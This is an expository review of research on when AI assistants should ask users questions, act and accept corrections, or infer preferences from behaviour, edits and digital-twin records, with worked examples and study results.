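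None of these experiments timed people while a live system adapted to their answers. The tests in which response times helped used simulated times or replayed recorded choices about food and money. In the one test on real judgments of AI-written text, response times did not help.

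## When is a question worth the user's attention?

A question takes up the user's time and helps only if the answer improves what the assistant does later. Trying an unfamiliar kind of response to see how the user reacts has a similar drawback, because the user may get a worse result this time. Survey respondents can answer a dozen or so questions without becoming much less consistent, but someone in the middle of a task may object to the second one.

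Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated the choice as a decision problem. The example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that analysed each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option has one utility if the user wants the calendar and another if they don't. Suppose the utilities are these:

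| Option | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Weighting each pair by its probability gives two thresholds. LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 83%, and open the calendar if it is above 83%.

Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If this extra harm lowers the 0.2 in the table to 0, the probability that the user wants the calendar has to reach 88% before LookOut opens it without asking. Users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. LookOut also waited longer after the user opened a long email, because people want to finish reading before they deal with a calendar.

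### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected value of the best action after hearing the reply, minus the expected value of the best action without it. Suppose a user wants version A of a document with probability 0.7 and version B otherwise. The right version is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0. Without asking, the assistant produces A, which is worth 7 on average. A perfectly reliable answer would guarantee 10, so it adds 3. The assistant should ask if the burden of answering, measured on the same scale, is less than 3.

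An answer that is 80% reliable adds only 1 to the average. If the user says "A", the probability that A is right rises to 90%. If they say "B", the probability that B is right is 63%, so the assistant switches to B. The assistant therefore follows the answer in both cases and produces the right version 80% of the time, for an average of 8.

Now suppose the assistant starts out 85% sure of A. A reply of "A" raises this to 96% and a reply of "B" lowers it to 59%. The assistant produces A either way, so the answer doesn't improve the output. A system that chooses questions by information gain would still count it as progress, because it carries 0.15 bits of information. In this example, a single reply is useful only if it is more reliable than the assistant's best guess.

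Two questions can be worth asking even when one is not. Starting from an 85% chance that "A" is right, the assistant could ask a second time whenever the first reply is "B", and switch to "B" if the user gives the same reply again. If the errors are independent, this produces the right version 91.2% of the time, which adds 0.62 and takes an average of 1.29 questions.

The value of an answer also grows with the number of tasks it affects. An answer that improves one document is worth 20 times as much if the same preference applies to 20 documents.

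### Acting first and accepting corrections

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that makes this calculation with a language model. When answering questions, it works as follows:

1. The language model proposes five interpretations of the user's request and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to one, serve as the system's belief about what the user wants.
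2. The model drafts five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under every interpretation, updates the belief, and estimates how good its response would then be.
3. It also estimates how good a response would be if it gave one immediately.
4. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and writing messages, and asks only if the best question still comes out ahead.

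The user can set the penalty for long messages through word limits, for instance 100 words for a message they read and 50 for one they write. Messages within the limit carry no penalty. Beyond the limit, the penalty rises steadily, and at twice the limit it equals the full value of a perfect response.

The assistant can also learn by acting, because a user who gets the wrong thing can often say so. Earlier methods usually left this out by assuming that the conversation ends when the assistant responds. Suppose again that the user wants A with probability 0.7 and the right version is worth 10. A question subtracts 1 from that value and gets a reliable answer, while a correction subtracts 2. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Acting first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4, so the assistant should produce A. Acting first remains better until a correction subtracts more than 3.3 times as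 much as a question. If the action is irreversible, such as sending an email, acting is worth only 7, so the assistant should ask.

REVOIR makes this comparison by simulating the corrections a user might give. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on ambiguous factual questions. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with generous word limits. The alternative method used the same beliefs and costs but valued questions by information gain.

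| Method | Corrections allowed? | Questions | Corrections | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVOIR | No | 5.6 | 0 | 0.553 |
| REVOIR | Yes | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain | No | 9.1 | 0 | 0.536 |
| Information gain | Yes | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |

The scores hardly differ. (Answering without any questions scored 0.495, and a model that was shown the correct answer and rephrased it scored 0.619.) The main difference is in the number of interruptions. Letting users correct mistakes cut the number of questions REVOIR asked by more than half, but reduced the number the information-gain method asked only slightly. At the tightest word limit, however, allowing corrections slightly raised REVOIR's combined total of questions and corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2.

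In the second test, a benchmark called ADAPT, models prepared meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles it had been shown as examples and 56% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, so roughly half of its lead came from those profiles, including profiles of people other than the user it was serving.

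REVOIR asked few questions on ADAPT mostly because it estimated that further answers would make almost no difference to the meal. The penalty for asking had little effect, since each question subtracted the equivalent of only 0.05 percentage points of satisfaction. However, REVOIR estimates the value of one question at a time, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

Corrections work only if the user notices the mistake, and the back-pain patient who gets a simplified answer may not notice. People may also let more mistakes pass than simulated users do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had human annotators judge 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and the annotators would have accepted 10.

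A response can also cover several possibilities at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of *Miracle on 34th Street* when asked who played Santa. At a higher reasoning setting, the model scored higher by answering directly than by using any of the methods that asked questions. The scoring did not penalize length, so it ignored the user's extra reading. Covering several possibilities suits a factual question better than a hotel booking.

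### Limiting the number of questions

A designer could cap the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested caps of one, two and three questions with eight language models. The models handled retail, airline, telecom and shopping requests from simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Steps that company policy required, such as checking the customer's identity, did not count towards the cap.

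Zhang and colleagues also wanted to measure how much attention each question demanded. They defined the attention cost of a conversation as the sum, over its questions, of

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how useful the answer promises to be, from 0 to 10. A language model assigned both scores without seeing the user's reply. Each question therefore costs between 1 and 3. Asking a customer to confirm their only order might score 18 for ease and 1 for usefulness, which gives a cost of 2. Asking whether they would accept a particular replacement might score 18 and 9, for a cost of 1.2.

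The table shows the average results. Reward is the benchmarks' own measure of success, out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Reward | Attention cost, compared with no limit | Share of the benefit of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 35.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 42.3 | 27% | 49% |
| 2 | 45.4 | 48% | 71% |
| 3 | 46.6 | 64% | 80% |
| No limit | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

With a cap of one question, the models kept 86% of their total reward, but they would have earned most of that without asking anything. They kept only half of the reward that asking adds. Leaving out the reward for asking nothing, which can be calculated from the other figures, therefore makes a cap look better than it is.

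The first question raised the reward by about 7 points, the second by 3 and the third by 1. Whether more questions are worthwhile depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a user who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention is better off with a limit of three questions than with no limit.

The right cap on questions also depends on the model. On telecom requests, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If a unit of attention is worth three points, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a cap of two or three, and the other five with a cap of one.

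Softer limits were less effective. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%. A rule that compared each question's estimated information gain with a threshold did not reduce it, which fits REVOIR's results with information gain. Under the same cap, checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut attention cost by a further 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. This check removed 20% of the least useful questions and 5% of the most useful. On the shopping tasks, it sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for things the shopper had asked for.

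Asking fewer questions is not always better. Shoppers in these tests had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, and models with no limit on questions uncovered only 31% of them. On research tasks, where users held up to 20 useful clues, limiting models to between one and eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16% and lowered scores by 3.1 points.

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations to test whether the cost formula matched people's impressions. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the judgments where they expressed a preference. Usefulness alone predicted their judgments almost as well (74%), while question length did barely better than chance (57%). When the number of questions differed, they found the conversation with more questions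 more tiring only 62.5% of the time. Pointless questions therefore seem to bother people more than long ones. However, the annotators were reading other people's conversations, and someone who has to answer the questions may feel differently.

### Several tasks competing for one person

Many people now have several AI agents working for them at once, and a question from one agent can delay the answer to another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this as a queue. Each agent has one task with one missing detail, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, it can search old records for the detail, work on other parts of the task, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, notifications and answers each carry a penalty in the model.

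Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should ask the user instead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the detail is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance.

Wang and colleagues proved that having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask sooner. An agent that still has prices to compare can ask immediately and compare them while it waits, whereas an agent with nothing else to do would waste that time and may as well search for the answer first. In one of their examples, adding one unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves can also lead to more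 questions, because asking early commits them to less, but the total cost still falls.

The best order for the person to answer questions depends on the whole set of tasks. Suppose purchase A is urgent and there is a 75% chance that its missing detail is in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and the chance for its detail is only 10%. The person should answer the question about A first, because the expected total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 for starting with B. If we add purchase C, whose detail only the person knows, starting with B becomes better, at 7.36 compared with 7.65 for starting with A. While the person answers the question about B, A's agent will probably find the missing detail in the records, which leaves the person free to deal with C. Scoring each task separately can't produce both orders, because adding C wouldn't change the scores for A and B.

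Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as tasks accumulate, so Wang and colleagues approximated it using pairs. For each pair of tasks, they calculated the extra cost of sharing one person instead of having one each. When both tasks need the person and have no other work left, this price is

min(w₁, w₂) / a

where w₁ and w₂ are the costs of delaying each task by one period and a is the probability that the person is available. If the delays cost 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the price is 2, because the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average.

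In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the resulting policy's loss was on average only 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan. It was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once and then asking. Compared with a similar policy that ignored the sharing, it reduced loss by only 2.3% with four tasks but by 12.1% with 48. For someone who runs a few agents and checks on them often, coordination may hardly matter.

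The researchers also had language models carry out purchasing tasks, with a program standing in for the person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, pricing shared attention saved 11% on average, though results varied widely between the ten sets of tasks. In their model, agents never act on a guess and every answer is correct, so an agent can't act first and accept a correction.

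### Learning by trying things

An assistant can also learn without asking, by giving the user something unfamiliar and observing the reaction. This is called exploration. An assistant that always chooses what currently looks best is following a greedy policy.

Suppose the usual format of a weekly summary is worth 6 to a user. A new format would be worth 10 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, for an average of 4.4. Trying it once therefore gives the user 1.6 less on average than the usual format. If it turns out well, the user gains 4 every week afterwards, so the trial adds an expected 1.2 per later summary and makes up the expected loss after two. A greedy assistant, which considers only the next summary, would never try it. Asking the user may lose less than a trial, but people don't always know whether they will like something they haven't seen.

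Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, showed that a greedy policy, which always picks the option that currently looks best, can sometimes learn as well as one that experiments, because varied circumstances lead it to try different options. For example, an assistant might give brief answers to urgent requests and detailed answers to complicated ones. If the user makes both kinds of request, the assistant sees how they react to both styles without ever choosing one that looks worse. If all the requests are alike, it may settle on whichever style did better at first and never learn that the user prefers the other.

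In their model, each situation is a list of features x, and the value of each option is a weighted sum of those features plus noise. The condition they call covariate diversity is that, for every direction u,

λ_min( E[ x xᵀ · 1{xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀ > 0

The term 1{xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the situations on one side of a dividing line, such as those where one option currently looks better. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much information those situations provide about the combination of features they reveal least about. If λ_min always stays above a fixed positive number, the system keeps learning about every feature, however wrong its current estimates are.

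With two options and enough diversity, the greedy policy's total loss grows no faster than that of the best methods. With more options or less diversity, it still succeeds with some probability but can get stuck permanently. Bastani and colleagues therefore proposed Greedy-First, which begins without exploring, checks whether its estimates are improving at the expected rate, and starts to explore only if they aren't. They also cite a comparison on 524 datasets in which the greedy policy beat a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400.

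Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, also found that small random variations can be enough for a greedy learner to do well, even when an adversary picks the situations, though the learner may need some initial data. Kang's theorem about user diversity implies that a greedy learner is sufficient when users differ enough. But these guarantees all apply to long runs of data. An assistant that has handled five tasks for someone may not have seen enough variety, and it needs some sign of how well each response worked, which users often don't give.

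A user who is given a poor option as an experiment may never benefit from the result. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) describes exploration as a burden placed on the current user for the sake of future users, and notes the concern that some groups may bear more than their share. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) adds that exploration may be unethical or even illegal in areas such as medicine. An assistant that experiments to learn one person's tastes burdens the same person who benefits, provided they keep using it, but when a company experiments on its first thousand users to build a population prior, most of the benefit goes to later users.

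A user who is asked a question at least knows that the assistant is unsure. A user who receives an experimental response may think it is the assistant's best effort and leave. Experimental responses are therefore easiest to justify when a bad one does little harm and is easy to notice, as with the format of a summary, and when the user knows that the assistant is trying something new.

### At the outset or along the way?

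Asking at the start lets every later task benefit from the answers, but the assistant doesn't yet know which preferences will matter. Suppose there are ten preferences, each with a 20% chance of mattering. Each question takes one unit of the user's attention, and the answer is worth three units if the preference turns out to matter. Asking all ten questions at the start takes ten units and returns six on average. Waiting until a preference matters takes two units on average and returns the same six. Waiting also gives the user a concrete case to think about, which should help if they haven't yet worked out what they want. But a preference for brief answers affects nearly every task, so it is worth asking about on the first day.

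Waiting too long within a task is costly, because the assistant builds on its wrong guesses. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 task variants and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. On one set of tasks that involved using software tools, the proportion in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts was as follows:

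| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Here the goal is what the agent should produce, and the input is the data it should use. Gulati and colleagues conclude that learning the goal is useful only near the start, whereas learning the input remains useful until about halfway. The table supports the claim about the goal better than the claim about the input. The benefit of learning either one fell by roughly three quarters between the 10% and 30% marks, and the three points that remained for the input are a small benefit for a test with at most 28 combinations of task and model per type of information.

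A late question can be worthwhile if the agent can still fix the work. In the paper's results on repairing software, agents that learned of a missing constraint after 90% of the steps succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned of it. These results contradict the paper's statement that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

In a separate test, the models did not ask early. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

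An assistant that asks questions during a task should avoid asking too often. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) gave a cooking robot a penalty for interrupting that is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the planned dish exceeds this penalty multiplied by the logarithm of the number of plausible dishes. With four dishes, uncertainty is at most 2 bits, and if the penalty falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the threshold for asking falls from 1.8 bits to 0.6. Meanwhile, the robot learns from what the person does, so some questions become unnecessary. The rule spaces questions out, but because it doesn't consider how useful an answer would be, the robot may ask about something that wouldn't change its next action.

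He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, extended the idea to several days. Their household robot combines what it sees with a record of earlier days and decides whether to ask about the person's general intention, about the specific help they need, or not at all. It saves the answers for later. In tests with ten simulated people, robots that could ask gave more accurate help than robots that only guessed. He and colleagues judge a robot by

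accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6, as does one that is right 90% of the time and asks a question every second step. The formula's penalty for asking doesn't depend on what is at stake. A robot that asks at every step and is always right scores 0.5, less than one that never asks and is wrong 49% of the time. That ranking may be fair when the robot is fetching a cup, but few people would accept it when the robot is handling medication.

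## Can a record of the person replace questions?

Most users leave plenty of evidence about themselves without being asked, which researchers call implicit feedback. They click on things, correct an assistant's drafts and explain their work to it, and some would let it watch their screen. Collecting this evidence takes none of the user's attention, but people act for many reasons besides preference.

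### Clicks and purchases

A click shows what someone picked from the options in front of them, and people tend to click the top one. Suppose a travel site lists two hotels, and an assistant initially considers the user equally likely to prefer either. Suppose also that a user who prefers the top hotel clicks it 90% of the time, and a user who prefers the lower one still clicks the top one 60% of the time. A click on the top hotel then raises the probability that the user prefers it only to 60%, while a click on the lower hotel raises the probability for that one to 80%. A system that ignores position gives both clicks the same weight. If it also ranks the hotels, it may treat clicks caused by its ranking as evidence of the user's taste.

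Repeated behaviour has a similar problem. Someone who orders from the same restaurant every Friday may love the food, or no other restaurant may deliver to their street. Both explanations predict another order next Friday, so more orders don't help to decide between them. It would help to see where the person orders from after a second restaurant starts delivering there.

### Computer activity

A system that sees the whole screen has more context. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, or about 1,800 hours. Its system, LongNAP, searches a user's history for similar moments and predicts what the user will do next. A language model then scored how closely each predicted sequence of actions matched the real one, from 0 to 1. Only 17.1% of all predictions scored 0.5 or more, compared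 with 26% of those the system was most confident about. That is impressive when a user could do thousands of different things next, but 0.5 is a loose match. One sequence that scored 0.52 had the right two websites but mostly the wrong actions.

Even a perfect prediction of behaviour may not show what the user wants. Shaikh and colleagues illustrate the prediction task with someone who snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. The obvious prediction is that they will snooze it again, but they might prefer an assistant that gets them out of bed.

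*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that also draws conclusions about the person. It reads emails or screenshots, writes statements about the user with a confidence score for each, and revises them as evidence arrives. Eighteen people supplied 200 emails each and judged 76% of a sample of the statements correct. Five others let the system monitor their screens for five days and judged 79% correct.

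Many of the statements were simple facts, such as where someone worked. A stripped-down version that considered each email separately was right 74% of the time, close to the full system's accuracy, although participants tended to rank the full system's statements higher. Some errors came from treating everything in an inbox as a sign of its owner's interests. One participant had received a phishing email, and the system inferred that they cared about its subject. Another said the emails in that account didn't represent their life. The system also inferred from a participant's delivery orders that they valued convenience and would pay for it, but someone who ordered delivery because of a broken leg would receive the same emails.

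### Edits to drafts

When a user rewrites a draft, the assistant sees both what it offered and what the user wanted instead. The edit resembles an answer to a preference query that nobody had to ask, but it may also add something the assistant could not have known.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 medical visits for which clinicians had corrected notes drafted by an AI product. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change unsupported by the model's input. For example, a doctor might add a recent test result that wasn't in the model's input, and a model trained to reproduce that edit learns to make up test results.

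Real edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues tested remedies on simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. Training on all the edits made the model's summaries more like those of clinicians, but also added unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported edits and the "personal" ones preserved much of the improvement and avoided most of the harm. Personal edits vary from one clinician to another, such as a change from prose to bullet points. They were removed because the model serves everybody, but they would be useful to an assistant learning one person's taste.

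*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that does roughly this with emails. It learns from edits to format or style and ignores edits to content, such as dates. This rule is sensible, but it also discards lasting preferences about content, such as always mentioning a deadline.

A more basic problem is that people often don't edit. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. Their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. A user may leave a draft untouched because it is exactly right or because they have settled for it.

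*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two systems with real people and simulated users, who revised AI-written summaries for a particular audience, such as children watching television. One system kept the five latest edits as examples for the next summary, and the other listed preferences it inferred from the edits. With GPT-4o as the user, both systems improved after a single edit. With real people, the example-based system showed no significant improvement over ten summaries. The list-based system did improve, but all eight of its participants seemed to be just cutting sentences, so Gröner and Chiou doubt that it had learned their style. It correctly noted that a user "shortened the summary significantly", but it did not record the lengths, and later summaries were no shorter.

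The final sample had only 30 people, after the researchers excluded 16 who left the first summary unchanged. They assumed that this summary always needed work. An assistant would also have to serve people like these, without any edits to learn from.

### Past conversations

Conversations with an assistant contain explicit requests as well as behaviour, so they can show preferences more clearly than clicks do. But a request to keep an answer short may apply only to one busy afternoon. *Promptile* (2026) deals with this by offering users fragments of their own earlier prompts and recording whether they accept, reject, replace or revise each one. If a user often removes a fragment in a certain situation, the system gives it lower priority in similar situations. The user still has to notice and respond to each suggestion, so this is partly a way of asking questions.

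An assistant might also try to infer a person's character from how they write. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving language models a person's Facebook posts and having them fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. Adding the posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and longer samples did not steadily reduce the error. The models often placed people with unusually high or low scores near the middle. They were GPT-4 and three open models, all now old, so newer models may do better.

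### Five hundred questions in advance

A developer could avoid much of this ambiguity by surveying or interviewing the person thoroughly once, then consulting the record for each new question. A language model given such a record and told to answer as that person is called a digital twin.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset for this purpose, *Twin-2K-500*. The 2,058 American participants answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers held back some of the answers, mostly to classic experiments on biases in judgment, and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them from the rest. Participants later answered the held-back questions again.

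For a yes-or-no question, accuracy is 1 if the prediction matches the answer and 0 otherwise. For a numerical question it is

1 − |prediction − answer| / (range of the scale)

so predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7%. The participants' own second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.7%, so the twins reached 88% of the participants' test-retest consistency. But random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of that consistency. Measured from random guessing instead of from zero, the twins covered 56% of the distance to the participants' own consistency.

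Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) then invited the same participants to 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, and gave their twins the same questions. The table shows how the twins' performance depended on the information the model had about each person. For each question, correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

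| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Using the full record was not significantly more accurate than using the 14 demographic facts, and only 0.014 more accurate than using no information. It raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still weak. The twins' answers also varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 measures.

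### How a high score can hide the individual

Accuracy and correlation can disagree because safe guesses score well on accuracy. Suppose four people rate a film 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A system that predicts 4 for everybody is off by half a point on average and scores 92% on accuracy, even though it can't tell the people apart. A system that predicts 4, 5, 5 and 6 puts them in the right order but scores only 83%, because it is off by one point each time.

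*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared twins and similar models with this kind of safe guess. Its baseline predicts each person's answer to a question as the average of the other participants' answers. If the others rate a policy at 62 out of 100 on average, it predicts 62. The baseline uses no information about the person, yet it was more accurate than the language models in all four datasets.

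| Dataset | Language model | Average answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| The follow-up studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The baseline has one advantage in this comparison, because it needs other people's answers to the question being predicted. A language model can attempt a question that nobody has answered before. But the result shows that a model can reach the reported accuracy without any information about the individual.

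Ahn and colleagues also measured how much there was to learn about how individuals differ. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to separate lasting differences between people from noise. About 61% of the variation in these deviations from the average was stable. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from some people giving higher answers than others in general, while the other 55 came from people's reactions to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less.

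An assistant needs these particular reactions most, because a user's tendency to rate everything highly raises every option equally and doesn't help the assistant choose between them. The language model recovered about 10% of the signal in these reactions from roughly 400 answers to other questions. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

### Better results from interviews

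*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports more success. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. They also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads this material and answers as each person.

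The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the model picks the participant's exact answer, so a close answer counts as wrong.

| Prediction based on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
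| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulations' score of 72.8% is 92% of the participants' own consistency. That ratio makes the simulations look better than they are, because always choosing the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation. However, the simulations beat this safe guess by 13.5 points before this adjustment, whereas a guess of the same kind beat the other models. Their gain covers two thirds of the gap between the safe guess and the participants' own consistency.

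Some of this came from looking up answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Looking answers up is reasonable for an assistant, which should use whatever the person has already told it, but it makes the result depend on how well the interview covers later questions.

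The study calls for some caution because three of its authors have founded a company that sells such simulations and a fourth owns shares in it, although the data collection came before the company. The interviews are also private, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test.

### Why the results differ

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues reached nearly opposite conclusions about digital twins of the same people. The first group compared the twins' accuracy with the participants' own consistency, while the second emphasized the small gain over demographics and the weak correlations. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original Twin-2K-500 test, the average answer reached 92.6% of the participants' consistency and the language model reached 89.0%.

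But the measure can't explain everything, since the interview-based simulations clearly beat the most common answer. How closely the new questions relate to the record seems to matter more. The best evidence comes from the economic games, which Park and colleagues ran with the same people, records and model. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given both interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. A two-hour conversation about someone's life and opinions helps predict their other opinions, but apparently not how they will divide money with a stranger.

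Twin-2K-500 shows the same pattern. On ten questions about policy support, the language model's predictions of how each person would react to particular questions accounted for 13.4% of the variation in people's deviations from the average. On 29 other questions, they accounted for 0.4%. Lasting differences between people were about equally large in both sets.

A German study also fits this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave language models the answers of 500 members of a long-running household panel and had them predict 183 other answers. Like the follow-up to Twin-2K-500, the study calculated correlations across people for each question, but its best correlation was 0.59, three times the follow-up's figure. The predicted questions came from the same panel survey as the record, so many were probably similar to questions the model had already seen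 answered. The follow-up used entirely new studies.

The models may also fail to use some of the information in the record. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model separately for each question, using the full records and up to 650 other participants' answers. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. Ahn and colleagues used a simple regression, which explained 15% of the variation in people's deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5% for the language model. Both methods had the advantage of seeing how other people answered the question. The results suggest that a language model leaves a good part of the record unused, but that most of what it misses isn't in the record, at least in a form these methods can find.

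A longer record helps less than a relevant one. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the social survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting for a task about exercise. They paid each person $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. Answering questions for two hours is also a far greater burden on the user than answering five about the task.

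A record can still make those questions quicker to answer. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, one participant who let the system watch their screen suggested that it check its less confident guesses with the user. Like a population prior, a correct guess from the record reduces the number of replies the system needs to become confident.

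## Do the savings hold with real users?

Most of the reported savings, including those of PReF and CAPE, come from experiments in which programs answered all or most of the questions. Researchers who test personalized systems on people usually measure whether the final result is better, not how many questions the system saved.

### Why researchers simulate users

Shenfeld and colleagues limited many of their experiments to simulated users because so few datasets record many people's judgments of the same items. Singh and colleagues also note that human judgments are costly and unreliable, and that it is difficult to recruit a sufficiently varied group.

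The cost may be manageable. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. Each person spent 2.5 to 4 hours at $15.55 an hour, so the 12,000 judgments cost roughly $800 to $1,200 in pay. A thousand participants would cost about $39,000 to $62,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a large AI company.

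Recorded judgments have other drawbacks, though. If a system chooses its own questions, the recording may not contain the answers it needs. The data also go out of date. Peng and colleagues point out that a new model may design different screens for the same request, so people would face different trade-offs. A simulated user can answer any question about any model's output, as many times as the researcher likes.

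### What simulated users leave out

CAPE's simulated users follow written instructions to answer briefly, stay consistent with a fixed profile, and say they have no strong preference if a question concerns something outside it. They always know what they want, never change their minds and never leave the conversation. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test noisy, inconsistent or evolving preferences.

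Inconsistency alone might mean that a system needs about three times as many answers from real users as from simulated ones. FSPO's simulated users erred about 3% of the time, so each answer carried up to 0.81 bits. People's repeated comparisons suggest a 20% error rate, at which an answer carries at most 0.28 bits. One method's relative saving over another could hold if both need three times as many answers, but probably wouldn't if one of them treats every answer as correct.

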